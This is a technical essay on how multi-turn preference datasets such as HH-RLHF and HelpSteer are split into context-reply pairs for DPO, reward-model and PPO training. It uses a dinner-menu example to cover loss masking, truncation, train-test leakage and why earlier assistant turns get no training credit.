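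The instructions for HelpSteer3-Preference repeat the HelpSteer2 rule about the final turn almost word for word, including the clause on clarifying questions. Annotators see only the filler replies, never the originals. The instructions do give earlier turns a larger role in three places:

- Coherence now covers the whole conversation. Annotators should check whether the final reply contradicts or repeats earlier turns, or changes style without reason.
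- If an earlier assistant turn contains real personal information, annotators should skip the task.
- Annotators can mark a reply down for failing to address a false premise, a mistake or an ambiguity in the prompt, but only if this makes the reply confusing or misleading.

The coherence rule could penalize a final reply for correcting an earlier one, because the two replies contradict each other. This should usually not happen, since overall helpfulness and correctness take priority over coherence. The ambiguity rule offers little support for the allergy question. A menu with peanut noodles is a natural answer to a request for a dinner menu, and under the guidelines this mark should not be used when a reply follows a natural interpretation of the prompt.

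For one part of HelpSteer3, annotators also wrote two to ten sentences on how helpful a reply was. For another, a separate group of annotators edited replies based on such comments. Wang and colleagues asked for feedback only on the last assistant reply, so all 81,642 replies with written feedback are final replies.

### Replies without a row of their own

A filler reply in HelpSteer does not have its own row, unlike the peanut noodle menu in HH-RLHF. Annotators judge the two final replies that follow it, and the dataset does not compare the filler reply with an alternative. Linking rows from the same conversation can recover judgments of earlier replies in HH-RLHF, but it would not recover judgments of filler replies in HelpSteer.

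About 71% of HelpSteer2 samples have only one user message, so annotators scored the first reply in the conversation. A reward model can learn from these samples what a good first reply looks like. But the data contains no examples in which annotators judged the first reply and the conversation then continued from it.

In HH-RLHF, a worker who writes "that's not what I asked for" has just read the assistant's reply, so the complaint is evidence about that reply. In HelpSteer, a user who wrote the same thing was complaining about a ChatGPT reply that has since been replaced with a filler reply. The user never read the filler, which may be better or worse than the original. For HelpSteer2, using the user's next message to assess a filler reply would also be circular, because NVIDIA chose the reply partly by how likely it made that message.

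## How conversations are flattened into context-response pairs

Flattening a conversation means splitting it into a context, a chosen reply and a rejected reply, so that a method designed for one question and one answer also works on longer exchanges. HelpSteer3 already stores these pieces separately, but HH-RLHF stores two complete transcripts, so a program has to find where the context ends.

### Finding the end of the context

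The original DPO code from Rafailov and colleagues splits the chosen transcript at its last "Assistant:" label. Everything up to and including that label becomes the context, and the rest becomes the chosen reply. The code then removes the same number of characters from the start of the rejected transcript, which leaves the rejected reply.

In the third row of the dinner example, the last label comes just before reply A, so the context has the expected five turns. Cutting the rejected transcript by length works because both transcripts begin with the same text, though the code doesn't check this. If a chosen reply continued with an invented user message and a second "Assistant:" label, the code would cut the chosen transcript near its end and the rejected one at an arbitrary point.

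TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, can compare the two transcripts and take their longest common prefix as the context, according to the company's *Data Utilities*, which documents version 1.12.0. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* recommends supplying the context separately, which makes this step unnecessary.

If the transcripts are lists of messages, TRL compares whole turns and finds the same five-turn context. But HH-RLHF comes as plain text, where the common prefix can extend into the replies. If reply A begins "You can save the evening" and reply B begins "You can still rinse the noodles", the common prefix ends with "You can s", in the middle of a word.

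Hugging Face's (2024) script for the HH-RLHF helpfulness data compares the chosen and rejected conversations character by character to find the text they share, then steps back to the last "Assistant:" label in that text. It also splits the context into messages with roles. Code quoted in the forum thread *What is the correct way to parse data for DPO?* uses a simpler rule, taking the last message as the reply and everything before it as the context. Both approaches split an ordinary HH-RLHF pair at the same point.

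NVIDIA's training library, NeMo RL, includes a formatter for HelpSteer3. In version 0.3.0, it copies the context field into the prompt and uses the sign of the overall preference to label the replies (NVIDIA, *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, 2025). A strong preference of −3 therefore produces the same training row as a slight preference of −1.

When the preference is zero, the formatter logs a warning and uses the first reply as both chosen and rejected. Identical replies give DPO no training signal, but NeMo RL has an optional extra loss that trains the policy to imitate chosen replies. If that loss is on, a tied pair would train the policy to imitate the first reply only because it came first.

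NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL*, which covers version 0.7.0, describes the newer format. Each example has a context and two ranked completions, and each completion must be a single response. In one example, the assistant has already named Paris as the capital of France, and the user now asks about Germany. The two completions are Berlin and Munich. The ranking doesn't apply to the answer about Paris, because that answer is part of the context.

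### Token boundaries

Even a cut at the right character can cause a small problem, because the way text divides into tokens can depend on what comes next. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. If the context ends with "Assistant:" and a space, that space may become its own token when the program tokenizes the context separately, although it is part of the reply's first token in the full transcript.

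The original DPO code cuts directly after the colon, so the space stays with the reply. Data-preparation code from Cerebras, an AI chip maker, uses a more general solution. It tokenizes the context alone and then together with the reply. If the tokens differ at the boundary, it moves the start of the reply back by one token. A mistake here usually affects one token per reply, so it matters much less than putting a whole turn on the wrong side of the cut.

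### Where the loss mask falls

After the split, training code usually rejoins the context to each reply, which gives two sequences per pair, and adds a loss mask that marks which tokens count in the loss. *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*, a pull request by albertvillanova (2026), discusses TRL code in which the mask is zero for every context token and one for every reply token. The torchtune library does the same with labels. In an example in PyTorch's *Preference Datasets*, every prompt token has the label −100, which the loss ignores.

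The mask leaves the probability of the menu out of the loss. The menu, the shopping list and the news about the allergy are still in the model's input as context when training computes the probability of reply A.

Some libraries set the mask by speaker instead. The default in PyTorch's *ChosenRejectedToMessages* is to train on assistant messages. The general masking function in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.llm_message_utils* also includes every assistant message by default, with an option to include only the final one. For the dinner row, the two kinds of mask look like this:

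| Turns | Mask set by position | Mask set by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The user's three messages | 0 | 0 |
| The menu and the shopping list | 0 | 1 |
| Reply A or reply B | 1 | 1 |

With the ordinary DPO loss, both masks give the same result because the text shared by the two transcripts cancels out. The results can differ if a developer changes the loss, for example by also training the policy to imitate the chosen transcript. A mask set by speaker would then make the policy imitate the peanut menu as well as reply A. On HelpSteer3, it would make the policy imitate filler replies that no annotator judged.

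NeMo RL also allows averaging the loss over tokens, which creates a subtler difference. If reply A is shorter than reply B, the menu and the shopping list make up a larger share of A's average than of B's, so they no longer cancel completely. Counting only the final reply avoids both problems.

A mask that selects turns by speaker also depends on correct role names. In an adapted copy of Hugging Face's HH-RLHF script, the chosen reply's role is misspelled as "assitant". A program that selects turns labeled "assistant" would skip that reply and train only on the rejected one.

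### Rows that are too long

Training code limits the length of each sequence to save memory, so rows that exceed the limit have to be shortened. According to a comment in PyTorch's torchtune code, the original DPO code shortens the context first and the replies only if necessary. OptimalScale's LMFlow toolkit uses the same order, and by default it keeps the end of the context and drops the earliest turns.

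Dropping early turns can remove the context that explains a judgment. If the dinner conversation were cut to its last user message, the model's input would mention a guest's peanut allergy but not the peanuts in the sauce. Reply A might then look overcautious, although the human judge had good reason to prefer it.

Hugging Face's TRL library now limits a sequence to 1,024 tokens by default and keeps the beginning. Hugging Face has deprecated the option to keep the end instead and plans to remove it in version 2.0.0. Truncation therefore cuts the final reply first, even though it is the only part that anyone judged. If the context alone takes up 1,024 tokens, neither sequence has any reply left, and the model learns nothing from the pair. If a few reply tokens fit, training compares the openings of the two replies using a label that refers to the full replies.

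Keeping the beginning is common in other libraries too. In the discussion of albertvillanova's proposal, another maintainer found that torchtune also does this by default and that LLaMA-Factory mostly does. OpenRLHF puts an end-of-text token after the cut, which could make an unfinished reply look complete. Axolotl drops overlong pairs, and the maintainers favored adding that option to TRL. Dropping these pairs seems safest for final-turn comparisons, although it removes the longest conversations from the data.

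Even keeping the end of a sequence caused a fault in an earlier version of TRL (0.16.0), as jdebaer reported in *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*. The library first padded short sequences on the right so that all sequences in a batch had equal length, then kept the last 1,024 positions. For a very short example, those positions could be all padding, leaving no reply tokens to train on. Hugging Face now instructs anyone who writes custom code for this step to truncate before padding.

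### How much of a pair is shared

HH-RLHF rows are mostly short enough to avoid truncation. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (Wang and Hegde, 2024) reports a median length of 186 tokens, less than a fifth of TRL's default limit. It also reports that the shared prefix is typically 2.15 times as long as a reply. At that ratio, a sequence of median length would have about 127 tokens of context and 59 tokens of reply, making it about two thirds context.

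A long prefix doesn't necessarily mean many turns. Wang and Hegde report a ratio of 6.34 for a HelpSteer-based dataset that they describe as single-turn chat, so the prefix there must consist mainly of long user messages. For HH-RLHF, the ratio counts user messages together with earlier assistant replies, so those replies make up less than two thirds of the tokens.

Standard DPO code processes the shared context twice, once before each reply. The second pass is unnecessary because a language model processes text from left to right, so its calculations for the context don't depend on what follows. Wang and Hegde put the context, the chosen reply and the rejected reply into one sequence. An attention mask, which controls which earlier tokens the model can use, keeps it from using the chosen reply when it processes the rejected one. They also number the tokens so that both replies start at the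 position right after the context.

This reduces the median HH-RLHF example from 372 tokens to about 245. If training time depended only on token count, the same hardware would process about 1.5 times as many examples per second. Wang and Hegde measured a gain of only 7% over the faster of their two baselines, because short sequences don't fully use a GPU. When they also packed several examples into each sequence, the gain rose to 41%. Sharing the prefix did not affect how well training converged.

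### Several rows from one conversation

Prefix sharing removes the repetition within a pair, but HH-RLHF also repeats text between pairs. The dinner conversation has three judged replies, so it becomes three rows that all begin with the request for a menu. Standard DPO code processes that request six times in one pass through the data, and prefix sharing reduces this to three.

Lambert calls this division of a conversation into rows "unrolling" and cautions that it can introduce bias. One likely source is that, if every row counts equally, a conversation with eight judged replies has eight times the influence of a conversation with one. Rows from the same conversation also share a topic, a worker and most of their text, so eight of them provide less independent evidence than eight rows from different conversations. A developer could give each row a smaller weight or draw one row per conversation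 in each pass. Both remedies require knowing which rows come from the same conversation, and HH-RLHF doesn't include that information.

The same gap makes it hard to keep training and test data apart. About 5% of HH-RLHF rows are in the test set. If Anthropic had assigned rows at random, a test row from a four-row conversation would have a more than 99.9% chance that at least one of the other three rows was in the training set. Assigning whole conversations to one set or the other would reduce that chance to zero.

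Such an overlap could inflate test accuracy. In the dinner example, row 1 might be in the test set and row 2 in the training set. The context of row 2 includes the menu the worker chose in row 1, so the training data contains the winning reply to a test question. The effect is probably limited if the loss covers only the final reply, since the model is not trained to produce the menu. It could be larger with an imitation loss and a mask set by speaker, which would train the model on the menu too. Even when the loss covers only the final reply, the model has trained on another judgment by the same worker about the same dinner.

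HelpSteer has less of this problem because each conversation produces only one comparison. A developer who splits HelpSteer2's individual ratings still needs to keep both replies to each context on the same side of the split.

### One reply per prompt in reinforcement learning

Anthropic's reinforcement learning used the same flattened contexts. Bai and colleagues created the prompts by removing both replies from each comparison pair in the training data. A prompt could contain several turns, but it always began and ended with a user message. The policy generated one reply to each prompt.

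The chosen and rejected replies thus influenced the policy only through the preference model. The earlier assistant replies, written by an older model, stayed in the prompt. *Agentic RL*, an explainer by a TRL maintainer, gives the general rule that reinforcement learning updates a model on the tokens it generates. With a prompt from row 3, the policy generates a new answer to the news about the allergy, so only that answer affects the update.

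In row 1, the policy can write a different first reply, including one that asks about allergies. But the exchange ends there, so nobody answers the question and the policy can't go on to write a safer menu. The preference model, which was trained on a row in which the worker preferred the menu, has to score the question immediately.

HelpSteer3 contexts can also serve as prompts. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.data.processors* module includes a function that prepares the dataset for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model by comparing the scores of several replies it generates to the same prompt.

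Bai and colleagues describe a full conversation as a trajectory but leave training over several replies to future work. Such training would require a separate model to write the user's side, because users wrote the recorded messages in response to the recorded replies. For example, if the policy asks about allergies where the recorded assistant proposed a menu, the next user message in the data still requests a shopping list for that menu.

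## Why the earlier replies receive no gradient

The gradient of a training loss shows how a small change in each of a model's parameters would raise or lower that loss. Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. In the third row of the dinner example, where the judge compares replies A and B, the peanut noodle menu could be penalized only if the loss depended on the menu's own probability or on a score for the menu. It doesn't in any of the standard methods. The menu's contribution cancels in pairwise reward models and DPO, it never arises in PPO, and the human ratings used in HelpSteer's regression describe something other than the menu.

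### Pairwise reward models

Suppose a reward model scores reply A at 1 and reply B at 0. The loss on the pair is about 0.31. A second model gives the same scores but subtracts five points from any reply that follows a menu proposed without asking about allergies. It scores A at −4 and B at −5, so the gap is still one point and the loss is still about 0.31. A third model that adds five points for the same mistake would also have the same loss.

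In general, let f(x) be any number that depends only on the context, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Then:

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + f(x) − r(x, y⁻) − f(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Collecting more pairs doesn't help estimate f(x), because it drops out of every pair. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified. Rafailov and colleagues describe the problem as well known and note that guarantees about the estimated scores usually require extra constraints.

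The gradient gives the same result. If p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the human's actual choice, the gradient of the loss is

−(1 − p) · [ ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) ]

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the parameters. A change that moves both scores by the same amount has no effect on the loss, while a change that widens or narrows the gap does. The reward model can therefore learn a lot from the menu. It has to connect the peanuts in the sauce with the guest's allergy to see why rinsing the noodles is risky. This teaches it how the history affects the choice between A and B, but not whether the history was any good.

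Each of the three dinner rows in HH-RLHF has its own free constant, so the data doesn't put their scores on a common scale. The sum of the three chosen replies' scores would depend on three arbitrary numbers.

A trained network still outputs a score for every transcript, so it has some f(x). This comes from its starting weights, side effects of learning other comparisons, and any normalization the developer applies. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects shifted the scores to average zero, which reduces variance. f(x) may partly track the quality of the history. If a reward model learns from many first-turn rows that rude replies lose, it may give a low score to any transcript with a rude passage. But this would be an extrapolation, and there would be no way to confirm or correct it using the comparison data.

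None of this matters for ranking two replies to the same context. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that scores differing only by an f(x) lead to the same best policy under the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty. This becomes a problem when someone compares scores across contexts, for example to judge whether the dinner conversation went worse than another. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues warn that a reply with a Bradley-Terry score of 4 for one prompt is not necessarily better than a reply with a score of 2 for another.

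### DPO

DPO has no separate score to shift, so here the question is what happens to the probabilities of the earlier replies. Let c be the tokens of the shared prefix, which in row 3 are the first five turns. The log-probability of a whole transcript is a sum over its tokens:

log π(c, y) = Σ log π(cₜ | c₍<t₎) + Σ log π(yₜ | c, y₍<t₎)

The first sum covers the prefix and the second covers the final reply. Subtracting the same expression for the frozen starting model π₀ gives the log-ratio of the transcript, which splits in the same way. Call the prefix part S, and the reply parts R⁺ for the chosen reply and R⁻ for the rejected one. If a developer forgets the loss mask and puts whole transcripts into the DPO loss, the margin becomes

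β · [ (S + R⁺) − (S + R⁻) ] = β · (R⁺ − R⁻)

which is the margin for the replies alone. With S = 2, R⁺ = 2, R⁻ = −1 and β = 0.1, the calculation looks like this:

| | Final reply only | Whole transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, chosen | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Difference | 3 | 3 |
| Margin (β × difference) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss, −log σ(0.3) | 0.554 | 0.554 |

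If S = 2, the policy gives the prefix about 7.4 times the probability that the starting model gave it. The loss would still be 0.554 if S were 20 or −20.

The gradient shows what happens to each token, which the equal losses alone do not. On this pair, it is scaled by β · σ(−0.3), or about 0.043. The chosen transcript contributes a term of that size that raises the log-probability of each of its tokens, and the rejected transcript contributes an equal term that lowers the log-probability of each of its own. The menu's tokens follow the same text in both transcripts, so their two terms cancel. For the same reason, the loss on row 3 doesn't penalize the policy for drifting from the frozen model's way of opening a conversation.

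The cancellation is exact only if both copies of the prefix get the same log-probabilities. In theory they do, which is why Wang and Hegde can process the prefix once for both replies. In practice, rounding can differ slightly between sequences of different lengths, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can switch off different parts for each copy. Either leaves a small remainder unrelated to whether the menu was a good idea. Masking the prefix removes the prefix terms from the loss.

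The cancellation can also extend into the final reply. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the DPO gradient token by token for a model that extracts structured records from text, where a correct and an incorrect output may differ in only a few tokens. Everything before the first difference cancels, so if replies A and B both begin with "You can", those words get no gradient either. After the first difference, even identical words no longer cancel, because the text before them differs. If both replies later contain "peanut", the word has a different probability and gradient in each.

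DPO also fixes the free constant f(x), though only by convention. With β log(π / π₀) as the score, the average of exp(score / β) over the frozen model's replies is 1 in every context, because the policy's probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this constraint selects one scoring function from each group of equivalent ones. The average is 1 after the peanut menu, as it would be after a question about allergies, so DPO's implied scores can't be used to rank one history above the other.

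### PPO and similar methods

In reinforcement learning the earlier replies don't need to cancel, because they never enter the calculation. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the gradient of the average reward is

average of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)

The only log-probability here is that of the new final reply. The menu comes from the dataset, so changing the policy's parameters doesn't change how often it appears in the training contexts.

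The calculation looks different if the policy writes the whole conversation. Gao and colleagues write T for the probability of the user's next message. The probability of the dinner conversation, given its first message, is then

π(y₁ | x₁) · T(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · π(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) · T(x₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) · π(y₃ | x)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The user's terms don't depend on the policy's parameters, so they vanish from the gradient, and the final reward multiplies

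∇log π(y₁ | x₁) + ∇log π(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) + ∇log π(y₃ | x)

The first term would penalize the menu for a bad outcome on Saturday. Standard RLHF on recorded contexts has only the last term, because the policy generated only the final reply.

A reward model that heavily penalizes the menu can't make up for this. Suppose it subtracts five points from every reply that follows the menu, so f(x) = −5. This adds −5 times the average of ∇log π(y | x) to the gradient. That average is zero because the probabilities of all possible replies always add up to one, so training can't raise or lower all of them together. The penalty therefore has no effect on average, even on the final reply.

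In a finite sample, f(x) adds noise. Rafailov and colleagues point out that without a suitable normalizing term, the gradient could have high variance, which makes learning unstable. PPO's value function reduces the noise, and GRPO removes f(x) completely by subtracting the average score of several replies to the same context. Scores of −4 and −5 then lead to the same update as scores of 1 and 0.

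Some researchers deliberately leave earlier steps out of the training loss. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues train models on math and coding problems. When a solution fails, the model identifies its first faulty step, goes back to the point just before it, and writes several new continuations. The loss masks the shared beginning and compares only the continuations, so differences in outcome are credited to the steps that differ.

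This looks much like training on a recorded conversation, but Samanta and colleagues also include full solutions written from the start of each problem, which give the early steps a gradient. With eight attempts per problem, they compared an even split between full solutions and continuations with two versions that used only continuations. The even split did best on most of ten benchmarks. This is only modest evidence about chat, because results on some benchmarks varied by several points between runs and a step in a math solution differs from a turn in a conversation. Still, RLHF on recorded contexts resembles the continuation-only versions, with the added disadvantage that an older model wrote the beginning of the conversation.

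### HelpSteer's regression

HelpSteer2's ratings allow a kind of training in which f(x) doesn't cancel. NVIDIA's reward model takes its internal state at the token that ends the reply and converts it into five numbers, one for each rated attribute. Training compares each number with the rating h that annotators gave, using the squared error:

( r(x, y) − h )²

Suppose annotators rate reply A at 4 and reply B at 2 for helpfulness, and the model predicts both exactly, so the loss is zero. If the model now subtracts one point from the score of every reply that follows the peanut menu, each prediction is off by one and the average loss rises to 1. The ratings therefore determine f(x). Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage over Bradley-Terry models, since a reply that scores 4 should be better than one that scores 2 even if they answer different prompts.

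The rating describes only the last reply. In another version of the dinner conversation, the assistant asks about allergies first and proposes a safe menu. On Saturday, the user asks how to keep the noodles warm and gets an excellent answer. Under the guidelines, that answer and reply A could both get a 4. The reward model would then learn to score both at 4, which is correct for the final replies, even though the menu is safe in only one of the conversations.

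The ratings could contain some indirect evidence about the history. If final replies tend to get lower ratings after a poor start, the reward model will learn to predict lower scores in such contexts, which a pairwise model has no data to support. But these predictions reflect how well the models in the dataset performed in each situation. An earlier reply with an obvious mistake might lead to high final ratings because the remaining task is easy, such as correcting one number, while a careful earlier reply might prompt the user to ask something much harder.

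NVIDIA's largest reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons, but this doesn't show that its scores are comparable across prompts. RewardBench checks whether the better of two replies to the same prompt gets the higher score, so adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to the scores would leave the result unchanged. The argument for comparability depends on the form of the loss.

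The common scale also adds little training signal for the earlier replies when NVIDIA trains a policy. The DPO pairs keep only the order of the two helpfulness ratings, so DPO treats a pair rated 4 and 3 the same as a pair rated 1 and 0. For PPO, Wang and colleagues combine the predicted helpfulness, correctness and coherence into one score, subtract the average over all HelpSteer2 replies and divide by the standard deviation. Because they use one average for the whole dataset, differences between contexts remain in the reward. But the policy generates only the last reply, so any part of the reward that depends only on the context averages out of the gradient, as in the example with f(x) = −5.

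### What "no gradient" means

"No gradient" means that the judgment on a row doesn't train the earlier replies as choices. When DPO trains on row 3, the loss has zero net gradient with respect to the menu's log-probability, so the preference for A over B doesn't directly train the policy to write that menu more or less often.

This holds for each row separately. In row 1, where the menu is the chosen reply, DPO raises its probability relative to that of the allergy question. A HelpSteer filler reply is not compared with an alternative in any row, so no human judgment directly affects its probability.

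The training program still uses the menu when it computes gradients. To calculate the probability of reply A, a language model turns each token of the context into internal vectors, and the tokens of the reply draw on these vectors through attention. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, passes back through the vectors to the parameters that produced them. A loss mask doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the context tokens from being scored as predictions. Training on row 3 can therefore change how the model processes a menu it is given. For example, the model may more easily pick up the peanuts in an old recipe when an allergy comes up later.

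The same parameters also write menus, so an update can change how the model opens a conversation as a side effect. For a small DPO step of size η, the change in the menu's log-probability is roughly

η · β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ] · ∇log π(y₁ | x₁)

The last product is an inner product. It is positive if the parameter changes that favor reply A over reply B also make the menu more likely, and negative if they make it less likely. The formula doesn't measure whether the menu was a good choice.

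Training on reply A could make the model more or less likely to ask about allergies in its first reply. In a simplified case, a single parameter controls how readily the model brings up allergies, and the model starts with a 12% chance of asking about them in its first reply. If training on reply A raises the log-odds of bringing them up by 0.5 in every context, the chance rises to about 18%, which would help the next user who plans a dinner. But reply A also gives instructions without asking anything first. If training reinforces that behavior instead, the model may become less likely to open with a question.

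Shared parameters also help explain why DPO can lower the probability of the chosen reply along with that of the rejected one. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives this effect for a single DPO step in a simplified language model. The inner product between the two replies' gradients grows as they share more similar tokens, which makes it harder to raise one reply's probability while lowering the other's. If a label doesn't guarantee that the chosen reply becomes more likely, it is a poor guide to how training affects an unlabeled opening.

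Rafailov and colleagues' experiment on HH-RLHF doesn't settle how large such effects are. They tested their models on single-exchange conversations, so they measured first replies. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved on the dataset's chosen replies. But HH-RLHF has many first-turn rows that train first replies directly, so the improvement could have come from those rows rather than from judgments of later replies.

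A better test would be to train a model only on rows with at least two earlier assistant replies, then measure how the probabilities of good and bad first replies changed. This would help check the common assumption that a model's conversational habits improve together, but no published study seems to have done it.

### Exceptions

In DPO, the terms for the earlier replies cancel only if both transcripts contain the same prefix and the loss weights the two copies equally. Several common changes to the training method break one of these conditions.

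The simplest is an added likelihood term, which trains the policy to imitate the chosen transcript. If the term covers the whole transcript, the prefix appears in it only once, so its gradient doesn't cancel. With a weight of 0.1 and the numbers from the earlier example, each token of the menu gets an upward push of 0.1, while each token of reply A gets about 0.143 from imitation and preference combined. The push on the menu is about 70% as large as the push on the reply the judge preferred, and it would be the same size whether or not the menu was good.

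Fodeh and colleagues add a likelihood term to restore the signal on tokens that DPO cancels. The term covers only the output, not the prompt, and applies to correct tokens that the model is still unsure about. When they lowered the confidence threshold from 0.87 to 0.25, so that the term covered fewer tokens, performance fell by an average of 18.3 points on one dataset and 4.3 on the other. The term also acts on tokens after the responses first differ, so the drop can't all be due to cancellation. But the drop does show that a likelihood term can greatly affect performance, which is a good reason to check which tokens it covers.

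Unpaired losses are another exception. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single replies labeled good or bad, so a transcript may have no counterpart with the same prefix. Without a mask, a good label pushes up the probability of everything in the transcript, including the menu, and a bad label pushes it down. Even if a developer splits a pair into one good and one bad example with equal weight, the effects don't quite cancel, because the size of each push depends on the transcript's own log-ratio. With the numbers above and KTO's reference point set to zero, the chosen transcript pushes the prefix up by 0.0240 and the rejected transcript pushes it down by 0.0249. The difference is small here, but it can grow if the labels have different weights or one of the examples is missing.

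SimPO, a relative of DPO, compares the average log-probability per token and uses no frozen model. If a developer averages over the whole transcript, the prefix stops canceling whenever the replies differ in length. Take a 50-token prefix, a chosen reply of 30 tokens and a rejected reply of 10. The transcripts have 80 and 60 tokens, so the coefficient on each prefix token is

1/80 − 1/60 = −1/240

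before any scaling that applies to the whole pair. The coefficient on each token of the chosen reply is 1/80, so training pushes each prefix token down a third as hard as it pushes each chosen token up. If the shorter reply had won, the prefix would get a push of the same size upward. The menu would become more or less likely depending on the length of two replies that came later, which is clearly not a sensible way to assign credit.

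Masking the context fixes this for the earlier turns, but not for words that both final replies begin with. If A and B both start with "You can", each of those tokens gets a coefficient of 1/30 − 1/10 = −1/15, even with a correct mask.

The remaining exception is a pair that diverges early. If the assistant's first reply is the menu in one transcript and the allergy question in the other, the transcripts share only the user's first message, and both replies can get a gradient. The user's later messages will probably differ too, so they no longer cancel. Unless a developer masks them by speaker, the policy will also train on them.

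Gao and colleagues create such pairs deliberately. Their method picks a turn at random, has the policy write two replies there, and continues both conversations to the end with a simulated user. The loss contains the log-ratios of the two replies at the chosen turn, and its target is the difference between the two conversations' final rewards. An early reply can therefore get credit for what happens later.

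Comparing the two finished conversations requires a reward that is meaningful across different histories. The conversations don't share a context before the last reply, so if the score has the form r(x, y) + f(x), the f(x) terms differ and don't cancel. A reward model trained only on final-turn pairs would therefore add an arbitrary number to the comparison between the menu and the allergy question.

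## What credit assignment the data implies

Training on a final-turn comparison attributes the judge's preference entirely to the two replies. In the third row of the dinner example, reply A gets the credit, reply B gets the blame, and the menu with the peanut noodles gets neither. This correctly explains why the judge preferred A to B, since both replies follow the same menu.

This credit assignment poorly explains why the evening went badly. Measuring how much harm the menu did requires comparing it with another first reply, and row 3 doesn't contain one. The menu gets zero credit because its effect wasn't measured, but this affects training in the same way as a measured zero.

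### What a comparison can reveal

We can put numbers on this with a shorter version of the dinner example. The assistant responds to the request for a menu by either suggesting the peanut noodles or asking about allergies. It then answers the user's next message, and the conversation ends. Each reply has a score for how good it is at that moment, and the conversation's total score is the sum of the two.

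| First reply | Its score | Better follow-up | Worse follow-up | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The peanut noodle menu | 7 | Reply A, a separate portion: 4 | Reply B, rinsed noodles: 1 | 11 |
| A question about allergies | 5 | A complete safe menu: 9 | A safe menu without dessert: 6 | 14 |

When every reply has its own score, r, the value of a reply is that score plus the value of the next state s′, averaged over what the user might say:

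Q(s, y) = r(s, y) + average of V(s′)

As before, V(s) is the average of Q over the policy's replies, and the advantage, Adv(s, y), is Q(s, y) − V(s). All three quantities depend on who writes the later replies. Researchers write Q*, V* and Adv* for their values under an ideal assistant that always gives the best reply.

With an ideal assistant, the state after the menu is worth 4 and the state after the question is worth 9. Q* is therefore 7 + 4 = 11 for the menu and 5 + 9 = 14 for the question. The opening state is worth 14, so the menu's advantage is −3 and the question's is 0.

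Now compare the follow-ups. After the menu, reply A beats reply B by 4 to 1. After the question, the complete menu beats the incomplete one by 9 to 6. The gap is three points in both cases, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 95% of judges will pick the better reply. The two sets of labels would look alike, although one state is worth more than twice as much as the other. In symbols:

Q(s, y⁺) − Q(s, y⁻) = Adv(s, y⁺) − Adv(s, y⁻)

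V(s) drops out, just as the context term f(x) drops out of the reward-model loss.

A rater who considers only the current reply prefers the menu to the question, 7 to 5. A model trained on that label opens with the menu, continues with reply A and finishes with 11 points. A rater who looked ahead would have chosen the question, which leads to 14. Comparisons made after the menu can't reveal the mistake, because they only show, correctly, that a separate portion is better than rinsed noodles.

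### Two readings of a label

A label could mean the chosen reply is better in itself, or that it leads to a better conversation. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies this distinction for short stretches of behavior in general. In the usual model, people prefer the stretch with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the stretch with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best available.

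A car near a brick wall illustrates the difference between partial return and regret. In one clip, the car speeds toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash. Most people would presumably prefer the second, which has less regret.

In a chat comparison, each stretch is a single reply. Its partial return is r(x, y), and its regret is V*(x) − Q*(x, y), the negative of its advantage. Putting these into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

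partial return: σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

regret: σ( Q*(x, y⁺) − Q*(x, y⁻) )

A reward model trained on the labels learns whichever difference the raters had in mind. The training code is the same in every case, so a developer can't tell from the code which difference that was.

The two readings lead to different views of the standard method. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers train several chat models, including ChatGPT and the models of Bai and colleagues, as if nothing came after each reply, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. A discount factor γ sets how much the future counts by multiplying a score one turn later by γ and a score two turns later by γ².

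In the example, the menu is worth 7 + 4γ and the question 5 + 9γ, so the question is better whenever γ is above 0.4. If labels reflect partial return, setting γ to zero needs a justification, and Knox and colleagues find none in the work they discuss. There is none in the labels either, because γ has no effect on the partial return of a single action, as the 2022 paper shows, so comparisons of single replies contain no information about it.

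If labels reflect regret, the learned score is an advantage, which already includes a reply's later consequences. The best possible strategy is then to pick the highest-scoring reply in each context. The policy doesn't need to look ahead because the rater has already done so. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why training on preferences works as well as it does.

### How far raters look ahead

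The best evidence for the regret model comes from a simple game. In the 2022 study, people learned the payoffs for driving a delivery van around a grid, practiced, and then compared short clips of the van's behavior. The final dataset has 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted them with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. It gave the recorded preferences a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return, which is a fairly small improvement. The participants also knew the rules and could work out where the van was heading, whereas someone judging a chat reply has to guess what a stranger will write next.

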